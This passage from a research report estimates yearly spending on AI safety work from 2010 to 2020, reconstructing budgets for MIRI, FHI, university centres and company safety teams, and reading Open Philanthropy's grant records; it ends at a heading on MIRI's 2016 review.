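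Adding up several years reduces the error but doesn't remove it. From 2010 to 2020, MIRI's revenue came to $34.6 million, 26% more than it spent. The most extreme case came just after this period, in 2021, when MIRI took in $25.6 million while its spending fell to $6.8 million. It spent more than it received in each of the next three years but still had $15.2 million at the end of 2024.

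## What FHI spent, and how much of it went on AI

FHI's spending is much harder to reconstruct than MIRI's, because Oxford handled its money and FHI filed no accounts of its own. FHI is known to have given only one calendar-year total for the decade, £1.1 million for 2016. Even a full set of accounts would not show how much went on AI, because the same people worked on several subjects. For example, Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired as an AI safety researcher, co-wrote a 2013 paper on how quickly a civilisation could spread between galaxies.

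Based on a reconstruction from grants and staff numbers, FHI spent about $18 million from 2010 to 2020, a little under half of it on AI.

### The surviving records

FHI's own reports are most useful for showing what its researchers did. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which Issa Rice began, lists achievements reports for 2005–07 and 2008–10, and an annual report for the year to September 2009, which matches neither the calendar year nor Oxford's financial year. The 2008–10 report mentions "about 10" private donations. After that, the *Timeline* lists only a brief overview of 2014 before a review of 2016, leaving a gap that covers the years in which FHI turned towards AI.

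From 2016, FHI's quarterly updates are good evidence of who was working on AI. The update for July to September 2016 describes each researcher's work in turn. Bostrom was writing about governance in AI development, and Armstrong was working with DeepMind on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

Sandberg's history gives FHI's main sources of money before 2017, with totals for several years at a time. Grant announcements add dates and purposes. Neither shows when FHI spent the money, which at Oxford could be long after the grant was awarded. Sandberg recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

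FHI gave the £1.1 million figure for 2016 to the first of the annual charity comparisons, in December of that year, but could not supply one for 2015 because a member of staff was away. It asked to be left out of the 2017 comparison and gave the later ones no financial figures. The 2016 total has some independent support from Open Philanthropy (2017), which explained a grant to FHI and put the institute's revenue and expenses at around £1 million a year each.

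A separate charity, the *Future of Humanity Foundation*, did file accounts. The Charity Commission's register shows that it was incorporated on 25 March 2020, partly to support FHI's work, and filed accounts for the year to March 2022. It existed for only the last nine months of the 2010–2020 period, and its accounts would not cover money that went straight to the university.

### Funders before 2017

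The table leaves out Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, whose grants to FHI researchers included $1.5 million for the Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC). The amounts come from Sandberg.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, core funding | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | General support |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change |
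| Private donor to the same programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 | Supplement |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Other private donors | about £535,000 | Before 2016 | Not stated |
| European Research Council | €2m | Awarded 2015 | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Leverhulme Trust | Not found | From about 2014 | Population ethics |

Sandberg says private individuals gave FHI a total of £760,000 before 2016. In the table, this is assumed to include the £225,000 supplement, because the shares of FHI's funding then come closest to those he gives for 2005–2016, which are 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

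But those percentages can't cover all the funding, because they leave no room for the European and Leverhulme grants. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that academic grants provided most of FHI's funding. Amlin's contribution works out at £225,000 a year, about a fifth of FHI's 2016 spending, and most of the rest must have come from grants that the percentages omit. Sandberg's amounts are therefore minimums for earlier years too, though closer to the true totals, because the largest of the missing grants arrived in 2015.

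The Oxford Martin School has published two different dates for the end of its support. Its page on the institute, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, says that direct funding ended in 2012, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says that funding continued until 2015. Both could be roughly right, because the core grant ended in 2012 but the technology programme's money lasted through 2014 and may have run into 2015.

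The purpose of the grants is also easy to misjudge. The *Timeline* describes the European grant as support for research on AI safety and existential risk, although its subject was decision-making under uncertainty. The technology programme paid for some work relevant to AI risk, but also for Frey and Osborne's well-known labour economics study of how many jobs automation threatens. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million founded the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new institute in Cambridge. FHI had close links with the centre, but counting the whole grant would overstate FHI's income.

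### From grants to yearly spending

For 2010 to 2014, the best available method is to spread each of Sandberg's sums evenly over the period it covers. The Martin School's core grant comes to £186,000 a year and the other private donations to about £54,000, for a total of £240,000 in both 2010 and 2011. Sandberg says FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years, so the total works out at £60,000 for each of the four, a plausible cost for an academic with an office and some support. If Sandberg's list omits academic grants, the true total was higher.

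The estimate then triples to £715,000 in 2012, when the core grant and the technology programme overlapped. Actual spending must have risen more gradually, because FHI hired the programme's researchers over the two years after it opened in September 2011. For 2013 and 2014 the estimate is about £750,000 a year, including £225,000 from Amlin.

The method doesn't work for 2015, because only Amlin and the private donors remain on Sandberg's list, at £279,000, and FHI was clearly not shrinking. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* is a better guide. It says that FHI grew by a third that year. If spending in 2016 was a third higher than in 2015, FHI spent £825,000 in 2015. If the growth happened steadily during 2016, FHI was spending at a rate of about £940,000 a year when 2016 began. The series uses £900,000 for 2015.

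The dollar value of FHI's reported 2016 spending, £1.1 million, depends on the exchange rate used. The figure usually quoted is about $1.38 million, based on the rate in December 2016, after sterling had fallen sharply following the Brexit referendum in June. The main series uses the average rate for the year, which gives $1.5 million.

There is no total for FHI's spending after 2016, and grants become a poor guide to it. Of the £1.62 million that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in 2017, £1 million was meant for reserves. Its 2018 award of up to £13.3 million included £6 million committed up front, enough for £3 million a year in 2019 and 2020. But Sandberg says a large part of the award remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy lacked the administrative capacity to hire people and later froze hiring.

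Staff numbers are more reliable. FHI probably peaked at around 40 staff in October 2019, the date Sandberg gives for its most crowded floor plan. At £60,000 each, they would have cost £2.4 million a year. That cost per head is extrapolated from a much smaller institute. It could be too low, because pay and rents had risen since 2010, or too high, because many of the later staff were junior researchers on two-year training posts. A range of £50,000 to £80,000 a head gives £2.0 million to £3.2 million a year.

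If FHI's spending grew steadily from £1.1 million in 2016 to £2.4 million in 2019, it would have spent about £1.4 million in 2017 and £1.9 million in 2018. That is growth of 30% a year, close to the third that FHI reported for 2016.

MIRI's tax returns provide a test of this method. Assuming a constant percentage growth rate between MIRI's 2016 and 2019 spending overestimates 2017 by 25% and 2018 by 10%, because most of the expansion came late. Assuming equal yearly increases instead overestimates 2017 by 50%. FHI's spending may have followed the same pattern, since Open Philanthropy still put FHI's budget at around £1 million in March 2017 and the Governance of AI Program started only towards the end of that year.

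The series uses the 2019 figure again for 2020. The faculty's freeze stopped FHI from growing, but Sandberg describes the loss of researchers that followed as eventual, so most of the staff were probably still being paid in 2020.

### How much of the work was about AI

Staff time and publications require some guesswork, but they are better evidence of how FHI divided its work than the stated purposes of its grants, which miss researchers paid from general funds. Maxwell's *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012) reports that FHI was paying Armstrong and Sandberg from money not assigned to any project until it could find grants for them.

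In 2010 nobody at FHI worked on AI full time. If Bostrom spent half his time on *Superintelligence*, AI accounted for an eighth of four researchers' work. If one colleague also spent a quarter of their time on the January 2011 AI conference and a survey of expert opinion published that year, the share rises to about a fifth.

The *Timeline* and Sandberg's history together place ten researchers at FHI in 2014. Four (40%) worked mainly on AI: Bostrom, Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Vincent Müller, who ran much of the conference programme. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Nick Beckstead worked on AI among other things, and counting half of their time as AI work raises the figure to 55%.

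There is no list of staff by team for 2019. In early 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute divided its research into macrostrategy (how present actions affect humanity's long-term future), AI safety, AI strategy and biorisk. If the four areas were of equal size, half the work was on AI. The later growth of the Governance of AI Program would raise that share, while the Research Scholars Programme, which started in 2018 and let young researchers choose among many subjects, would lower it. An AI share of 40% to 60% seems reasonable.

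Counting publications gives lower figures for 2014 and 2019. The table below counts new books, papers and reports in the three years centred on each date, leaving out reprints, talks and blog posts. One count uses the works Sandberg cites in his chapters on existential risk, macrostrategy, effective altruism, technology and human enhancement, and the other uses the publications listed in the *Timeline*.

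| Year | Staff time on AI | AI works cited by Sandberg | AI works in the *Timeline* | Best estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 13–19% | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 of 4 | 20% |
| 2014 | 40–55% | 5 of 22 (23%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 50% |
| 2019 | 40–60% | 5 of 19 (26%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 50% |

The publication counts are based on small samples of FHI's output, which included 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 alone. The counts also depend on the compiler's interests. Sandberg, who worked on human enhancement and brain emulation, cites many papers on both. A more basic problem is that every work counts equally, so *Superintelligence*, which took up much of Bostrom's time for five years and occupied a study group, counts the same as a short paper on drugs for falling out of love. Since FHI's main cost was people, the best estimates give more weight to staff time.

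Farquhar's figures for the field provide another check. CEA's table gives $0.95 million for non-profit technical work in 2014, which matches MIRI's tax return, and $0.80 million for AI strategy. Farquhar says nearly all the work that year took place at MIRI and FHI, so the $0.80 million must be FHI's. That is about 65% of the $1.24 million that the grants imply FHI spent in total.

This is probably too high for the definition of AI safety work used here. Amlin's money makes up 30% of the estimated budget, so AI could have taken at most 70%. For Farquhar to be right, more than nine tenths of FHI's other work in 2014 must have concerned AI, leaving almost nothing for population ethics, brain emulation or the study of automation and jobs. He describes FHI's half of the field as work on macrostrategy, and he may have counted more of it as AI safety than a strict definition allows. However, he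 based his estimate on FHI's projects at a time when he could ask the people involved. If FHI had grants that Sandberg doesn't list, its budget was larger and $0.80 million would be a smaller, more plausible share.

Farquhar's later figures are less helpful. His total for AI strategy rises 61%, from $0.93 million in 2015 to $1.50 million in 2016, though his text puts the growth at about 20%. SAIRC may explain this. Under his spending schedule for the Future of Life Institute's grants, SAIRC used 37% of its $1.5 million in 2016, or $555,000, which is nearly the whole increase. This makes his AI strategy total as large as FHI's entire budget, in a year when FHI was also hiring for biosecurity. Some of the $1.50 million belonged to smaller groups, but the most likely reason the total is so high is that SAIRC spent its grant more slowly than he assumed.

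### The resulting series

The fraction rises evenly from 20% in 2010 to 50% in 2014 and then stays there. The figures for AI were calculated before rounding.

| Year | Total, £m | Basis | $ per £ | Total, $m | AI fraction | AI part, $m |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 0.24 | Inferred from grants | 1.55 | 0.37 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 2011 | 0.24 | Inferred from grants | 1.60 | 0.38 | 28% | 0.11 |
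| 2012 | 0.72 | Inferred from grants | 1.59 | 1.1 | 35% | 0.40 |
| 2013 | 0.75 | Inferred from grants | 1.56 | 1.2 | 43% | 0.50 |
| 2014 | 0.75 | Inferred from grants | 1.65 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 2015 | 0.9 | Missing; bridged | 1.53 | 1.4 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 1.1 | Reported by FHI | 1.36 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2017 | 1.4 | Missing; bridged | 1.29 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 2018 | 1.9 | Missing; bridged | 1.34 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.3 |
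| 2019 | 2.4 | Inferred from staff | 1.28 | 3.1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2020 | 2.4 | Missing; 2019 repeated | 1.28 | 3.1 | 50% | 1.5 |

The AI column adds up to $8.4 million. The lowest AI shares the evidence supports are about half the best estimates throughout, which means 10% in 2010 and 25% from 2014. The 25% is roughly what the publication counts imply for the later years. With those shares, the total would fall to about $4 million. Using Farquhar's 65% from 2014 onwards would instead raise it to nearly $11 million.

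Errors in the total budget add to this, and they matter most in 2019 and 2020, when the range of staff costs alone allows a total anywhere from $2.6 million to $4.1 million a year. Oxford is subject to the UK's Freedom of Information Act, so a request for the yearly totals of FHI's university accounts might provide real figures to replace most of the inferred ones.

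## What other organisations spent

Sebastian Farquhar estimated that more than 50 organisations had some programme of AI safety work by 2016. His figures cover 2014 to 2016, with a forecast for 2017. For later years, the annual charity comparisons give budgets for most of the charities and for the main university centres. Company spending at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, a research group within Google, is the hardest to estimate. By 2018 those three probably spent more on AI safety than all the other organisations combined, excluding MIRI and FHI.

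### Farquhar's estimate

Farquhar counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He looked for projects that described themselves that way and added others that people in the field named. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the proportion from its mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and verification and transparency research done for other reasons, so his scope is close to this report's definition.

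His table sorts the spending by type of work, in millions of dollars.

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
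| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not set |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

MIRI makes up nearly all of the non-profit row, based on its tax returns. In 2015 MIRI and the companies each increased their spending by $0.70 million, which accounts for all but $0.13 million of that year's growth.

Farquhar's text gives $10.5 million for 2017, $1.4 million more than his table. Most of the difference is probably due to the Center for Applied Rationality. He had no 2017 budget for it, so he left it out of the table but assumed $1 million for his charts. About $0.4 million remains unexplained. Spending rises by 39% using the table's total and by 60% using the text's.

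Both totals are weak evidence of spending in 2017. In the version on AI Impacts, Farquhar calls his 2017 data "a very loose guess". Outreach rises more than sixfold in the table and accounts for more than a third of the growth, but he doesn't explain the rise and says elsewhere that little focused outreach was going on.

The Center for Applied Rationality spent $920,000 in 2015, but the table has nothing for it that year and only $40,000 for rationality training in 2016. Counting its whole budget would raise the 2015 total by 28%. The main series leaves it out because its early courses taught reasoning in general, and it announced a more direct focus on AI only towards the end of 2016. But a 2017 total that includes its full budget isn't comparable with earlier totals that don't.

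The company figures have a bigger problem, because they may be based on Farquhar's estimates of headcount. He assumed that each researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the table's $1.6 million for 2016 would pay for 5.3 full-time researchers, and its $0.7 million for 2015 would pay for 2.3. He thought that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. If he meant 0.5 to 1.5 at each company, the midpoints add up to 5.5, close to the 5.3 implied by the 2016 figure.

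It looks as though he charged a full year's cost for everyone employed at the end of the year, even though he says that most of DeepMind's new researchers had only just arrived. If the companies had 2.3 researchers for nearly all of 2016, they spent about $0.7 million. Steady growth from 2.3 to 5.3 would have cost $1.15 million. The main series uses $1.0 million, which lowers Farquhar's total for 2016 by 9%. (If he meant 0.5 to 1.5 researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain together, even a full year of the year-end staff would have cost only about $1.35 million.)

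### The Future of Life Institute's grants

Universities first appear in the table in 2016, mostly because of one donor. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million to distribute, and its first round, in 2015, came to about $7 million in recommended grants. An anonymous board of AI researchers chose the projects. Many recipients were university researchers, but MIRI, FHI and AI Impacts also received money. So did Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later joined OpenAI.

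Much of FLI's first round went to fairly short-term research on narrow AI systems. For example, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues used FLI money to study how to get useful work from a crowd when some members are careless or dishonest. The main series includes such grants because the funder's purpose was to make AI safe, though classifying each paper by its contents would probably exclude many of them. In 2018 a second round gave $2 million to ten people, mostly university professors, with more emphasis on advanced general AI. By then FLI had awarded most of Musk's money.

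One of FLI's first-round grants created the Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC). Open Philanthropy paid for part of that grant, so Musk did not fund all of FLI's awards. SAIRC's spending is counted under FHI, and FLI's grants to MIRI are counted under MIRI, so the total for other organisations includes neither.

The table shows roughly how much went elsewhere. Farquhar's ethics row probably consists entirely of FLI grants, because it falls from $0.19 million in 2016 to $0.16 million in 2017, which matches his schedule for those grants (37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later). If FLI also paid for all the university work in 2016, that year's $1.22 million was 37% of about $3.3 million in grants. Those grantees would have spent $1.0 million in 2017, leaving nearly $0.5 million of his university forecast for new centres. The university and ethics grants together would total about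 $3.8 million.

Farquhar's assumption that grantees spent nothing in 2015 matters more than the exact split across later years. If they had started in the middle of 2015 and spent the $3.8 million evenly over three years, about $0.6 million would fall in 2015 and the 2016 figure would barely change. FLI also funded the research project behind Farquhar's estimate, though the spending schedule doesn't obviously make FLI's programme look better.

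### The annual charity comparisons

The reviewer, a donor deciding where to give, published the charity comparisons each December from 2016 to 2021. They include budgets so that readers can weigh each organisation's research against its cost. Most of the financial figures came from the organisations, several of which also checked a draft of the section about their work.

The comparisons appeared before the end of each year, so their figures for the current year are always estimates. The following year's edition often gives a better one. In 2019 the reviewer reported that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group then called the Foundational Research Institute, had spent $1.125 million that year. In 2020 the reviewer revised the 2019 figure to $1.4 million and attributed the difference to exchange rates, travel and a move to Britain. The best source for each year's spending is therefore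 the latest edition that reports it.

Several organisations besides FHI are missing from the comparisons or only partly covered. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) asked the reviewer to remove its section after the 2018 edition came out, and the reviewer reluctantly agreed. AI Safety Camp, which brings new researchers together to work on short projects, did not reply to a request in 2019. The comparisons discuss DeepMind's and OpenAI's research but give no safety budget for either, because the reviewer thought small donations could make little difference there.

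The reviewer disclosed ties to the field. They had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had once applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at most of the organisations but not at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). They had given to MIRI for many years, but stopped in 2018 because MIRI no longer published most of its research. These ties could have affected the reviewer's judgement of whose papers were best, but are much less likely to have affected the spending figures, which for MIRI are close to those on its tax returns.

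### Budgets of charities and university centres

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, is the largest university group in the comparisons that works mainly on AI safety. Much of its work is on how machines can infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies AI alongside other dangers such as nuclear war, as does GCRI, a small group whose members work in different places. AI Impacts researches questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, tests ways to break hard questions into parts that people can check.

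The table gives the latest reported figure for each year. CSER's figures from 2018 onwards are for the financial year ending in that year.

| Organisation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CHAI | – | – | – | $1.45m | $2.0m | $1.65m |
| CSER | – | – | £0.75m | £0.79m | £0.80m | £0.85m |
| GCRI | $98,000 | $170,000 | $117,000 | $140,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
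| AI Impacts | – | – | $60,000 | $90,000 | $316,000 | $325,000 (plan) |
| Ought | – | – | – | $0.5m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | – | – | $0.84m | $1.4m | $1.1m |
| BERI | – | – | – | – | $3.5m | $3.1m |

An award can be a very poor guide to a single year's spending. CHAI began with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders, but two years later it was spending only $1.45 million a year. Budgets were not much more reliable. CHAI spent two thirds of its budget of about $3 million for 2019, and in 2020 it spent 23% less than planned. CSER's spending for 2019–20 was 22% below plan, and Ought spent less than half of its $2.5 million budget. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall in 2020, but not CHAI's in 2019. MIRI, by contrast, exceeded its budgets in both years. Using budgets for every organisation would therefore understate MIRI's spending and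 overstate the rest of the field's.

Only part of CSER's and GCRI's spending went on AI, as with FHI, so the main series counts a fraction of each. The reviewer thought that a bit less than half of CSER's 2017 budget went on AI risk, and the series uses 45% for every year. After conversion to calendar years and dollars, that is slightly under $0.5 million a year from 2017 to 2020. For GCRI the series uses half, because its papers in the comparisons are split roughly evenly between AI and other subjects, including nuclear war, asteroids, food supply and catastrophic risk in general. The sums are so small that a more accurate fraction would barely change the totals.

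MIRI handles AI Impacts' finances, so AI Impacts' expenses may already be on MIRI's Form 990. The main series leaves AI Impacts out of the other organisations because including it could count the same money twice. At most, this moves about $0.3 million a year from their total to MIRI's.

BERI's spending is even harder to estimate. It mainly helps university groups, for example by hiring engineers and assistants for FHI, CSER and CHAI when hiring through the university would be difficult. It also used to pass on Jaan Tallinn's money, and from December 2018 to November 2019 it made grants of $1.6 million, including $600,000 to MIRI. If those grants are part of the $3.5 million it spent in 2019, at most $1.9 million went on its own activities. Some of that supported work on risks other than AI. The main series includes $1 million a year for BERI in 2019 and 2020, a rough allowance that may overlap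 with the estimate of FHI's staff costs.

The series leaves out some much larger sums. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, but it worked mainly on near-term AI issues. So did the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, despite its close links with CSER. Farquhar mentions a $27 million centre at the MIT Media Lab whose exact plans were still unspecified. That award is four times his total for the whole field in 2016, and including it would have made every other decision about the denominator almost irrelevant.

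The series probably understates university spending. The Australian National University produced what the reviewer called a surprisingly large number of relevant papers, but there is no budget figure for its AI safety work. Ordinary academic salaries paid for at least some of this kind of research, and neither Farquhar's table nor the comparisons would show that cost.

### Safety researchers at companies

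Total company budgets don't show how much was spent on safety. OpenAI reportedly had $1 billion pledged to it in 2016, and Microsoft later agreed to invest another billion, but safety was only one part of OpenAI's work. The same applies to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. A very rough alternative is to estimate how many people worked on safety and what each of them cost.

Farquhar's figures imply 5.3 full-time researchers at the end of 2016, and comparing later years with that figure gives some idea of how fast the teams grew. In 2018 the reviewer discussed 16 pieces of work from the three companies, including DeepMind's simple test environments for unsafe behaviour and OpenAI's proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The reviewer named 14 people who worked on those pieces and referred to many of their co-authors only as "et al.". But some of the people named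 must have spent only part of their time on safety, since one of the papers describes safeguards for an AI system that cools Google's data centres.

Sixteen full-time researchers is a reasonable central estimate for 2018. The high estimate of 30 allows for about two full-time researchers for each of the 14 people named. The low estimate of eight, rounded to a whole number, starts from 4.5 researchers at the end of 2016, the lower reading of Farquhar's staff numbers, and adds a third each year, the growth rate FHI reported for 2016. It would require most of the 14 to have been part-time.

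The central and high estimates grow by half each year after 2018. This may be too fast, because the reviewer discussed only ten pieces from DeepMind and OpenAI in each of 2019 and 2020. But those lists leave out papers on which company researchers helped a lead author from another organisation, and OpenAI had said in 2018 that it expected to publish less. DeepMind also kept hiring from elsewhere in the field. One of the most productive safety researchers at the Australian National University had joined by 2018, and the editor of CHAI's newsletter was about to join at the end of 2020.

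The cost per researcher is uncertain too. The central estimate keeps Farquhar's $300,000 for 2017 and uses $400,000 from 2018. It rises because his figure was meant to cover computing and overheads as well as pay, and by 2019 even MIRI was paying one employee more than $400,000. The low estimate stays at $300,000 throughout. The high estimate uses $600,000, since senior staff at companies could easily have cost more than MIRI's.

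| Year | Researchers: low, central, high | Low cost, $m | Central cost, $m | High cost, $m |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 6, 8, 12 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 2018 | 8, 16, 30 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 18.0 |
| 2019 | 11, 24, 45 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| 2020 | 15, 36, 68 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 40.8 |

The high estimate of the 2020 cost is nine times the low one, and narrowing that range would take better data. A list of who worked on the safety teams each year would help far more than a better figure for pay, because the range for staff numbers is more than twice as wide as the range for cost per person. Former team members could probably compile one from memory.

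### Spending that may be missing from 2010 to 2013

Farquhar wrote that MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work in 2014. Other organisations may have done some before then. GCRI had existed since 2011. If it spent as much each year as it did in 2015, and half of that was for AI, the records are missing about $50,000 a year. CSER's founders announced it in 2012, but it didn't hire anyone until 2015, so it can't have spent much before then. The Foundational Research Institute began in 2013 and probably spent little, if anything, that year.

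Academics who wrote about AI risk on an ordinary salary are a more likely gap. Suppose four of them each cost their university $150,000 a year and spent a quarter of their time on it. That would add $150,000, three times as much as GCRI's AI work, and would not appear in any grant list. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is another possible gap. Farquhar lists no company spending even for 2014, but he estimated researchers' time from conversations more than two years later, when people could easily have forgotten a few months of part-time work.

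Unpaid work, such as volunteers' writing on LessWrong, is not missing spending and stays out of the total.

The main series assumes that everyone other than MIRI and FHI spent a combined $0.1 million a year from 2010 to 2014, with an upper limit of $0.3 million a year. This figure is little more than a guess, but the evidence does not support assuming zero. An unknown project would have had to spend several hundred thousand dollars a year to exceed the upper limit, and later reviewers would probably have noticed its papers or staff.

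### The resulting series

The table combines these estimates, in millions of dollars. The university column adds CHAI's spending to FLI's university and ethics grants. It applies Farquhar's schedule to both rounds of grants, starting the second in 2019, and assumes CHAI spent $0.7 million in 2017, about half its 2018 figure. The last group covers CSER, GCRI, Ought, the Center on Long-Term Risk and BERI, plus outreach in 2016 and 2017, with both years at the 2016 level. For CSER's missing early years, the table uses $0.05 million in 2015 and $0.2 million in 2016.

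| Year | Universities | Companies | Other groups | Total | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010–14, each year | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0–0.3 |
| 2015 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8–1.4 |
| 2016 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.6–3.5 |
| 2017 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 4.4–9.8 |
| 2018 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 7.0–22.6 |
| 2019 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 | 10.2–33.9 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 20.6 | 10.7–47.0 |

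From 2016 onwards, the range reflects only uncertainty about companies. For 2015, it allows for the possibility that FLI's grantees started early. The last group jumps between 2018 and 2019 partly because BERI has no figure for 2018, though it was already operating then. The totals also exclude university groups whose AI safety work appears only in Open Philanthropy's grants, so the figures from 2017 onwards are incomplete.

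## Reading Open Philanthropy's grant records

Open Philanthropy's large AI-related awards from 2015 to 2020 total at least $117 million, counting half of FHI's funding as AI funding. MIRI and FHI received about a fifth of that. Without one grant to OpenAI and one to a policy centre in Washington, their share would be about 70%.

### What the database records

Open Philanthropy's public database lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Many grants also have a page that explains their purpose and gives their duration, though some pages omit the duration. For example, the page for MIRI's 2020 grant does not give one, although MIRI (2020) announced that the money was for two years. The records rarely show yearly payments.

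The focus area is a poor guide to what a grant paid for. Open Philanthropy filed only one of FHI's grants, the 2017 general support grant, under AI. It filed the much larger 2018 award under global catastrophic risks, though part of that money went to the Governance of AI Program. Counting only the grants marked as AI therefore leaves out about 88% of what FHI was awarded from 2016 to 2020, but the full total includes biosecurity funding.

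In a footnote to *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an Open Philanthropy staff member guesses that less than 35% of each general grant to FHI supported AI governance, but says the true portion is typically unknown. Any funding for technical AI safety work would be in addition to that share.

Open Philanthropy also changes amounts after publication. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy added money to that grant in November 2019 and replaced the original figure with the new total of $2,652,500. MIRI expected about $1.06 million in 2020 as "the second half" of the grant, so the original figure was probably about $2.12 million and the addition about $0.53 million.

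Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, keeps a separate database, and the two databases differ. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 for a grant that Open Philanthropy lists at $7,703,750. The $1.46 million difference was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo and other funders supplied the money, so MIRI's total stayed the same.

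Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving has made its older records harder to use. According to the *Open Philanthropy* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the old address of MIRI's 2019 grant now leads to a general page about Coefficient Giving's funds. The wiki itself lists 2,625 of the funder's grants, including one from August 2015, and labels the AI grants "Navigating Transformative AI". Its list may not include every grant from 2015 to 2020, so an archived copy of the old database is the safest source.

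### The largest grants

The table lists AI-related awards of at least $500,000. Most of the amounts come from Open Philanthropy's own pages. Those for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) come from Longterm Wiki, with the FLI amount taken from its page *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length |
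|---|---|---:|---|
| August 2015 | FLI | $1.2m | Not stated |
| 2016 | CHAI | about $5m | 5 years (assumed) |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year |
| 2017 | FHI, general support | $1,995,425 | Not stated |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30m | 3 years |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4m | 4 years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75m | 3 years |
| July 2018 | FHI, several risks | $12,250,810 | 3 years |
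| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55m | 5 years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years |
| February 2020 | FHI, doctoral positions | $939,263 | Not stated |
| May 2020 | FHI, Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 | Not stated |
| November 2020 | MIT, AI trends | $550,688 | Not stated |

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives a ceiling of £13,428,434 for FHI's 2018 award, about $18 million at that year's average exchange rate. The award is often misremembered as $13.4 million, with pounds mistaken for dollars. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of the award by the last of five revisions, in January 2021, and the rest depended on whether FHI could hire people.

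CHAI's figure is approximate because Open Philanthropy and others together provided its starting funds of more than $5 million. The assumed length matches that of an $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a more typical university grant, for technical research in an established machine-learning group.

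CSET's grant could be counted in either 2018 or 2019. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Coefficient Giving calls it the largest recommendation of 2019 but says it had already included the grant in its review of 2018.

The list is missing grants to Ought, to the students Open Philanthropy supported as AI Fellows, and to machine-learning researchers at other universities. Nearly all of that money went to people outside MIRI and FHI, so the two institutes' share of the listed grants is larger than their share of the total. By design, the list also excludes $4.8 million for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice on many subjects, although Open Philanthropy made the grant partly for AI governance.

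Readers who search the records for a charity's name could also credit it with grants that only passed through it to another organisation. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 through MIRI and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*, gave the Centre $450,000 through BERI. Both grants fall below the table's threshold.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

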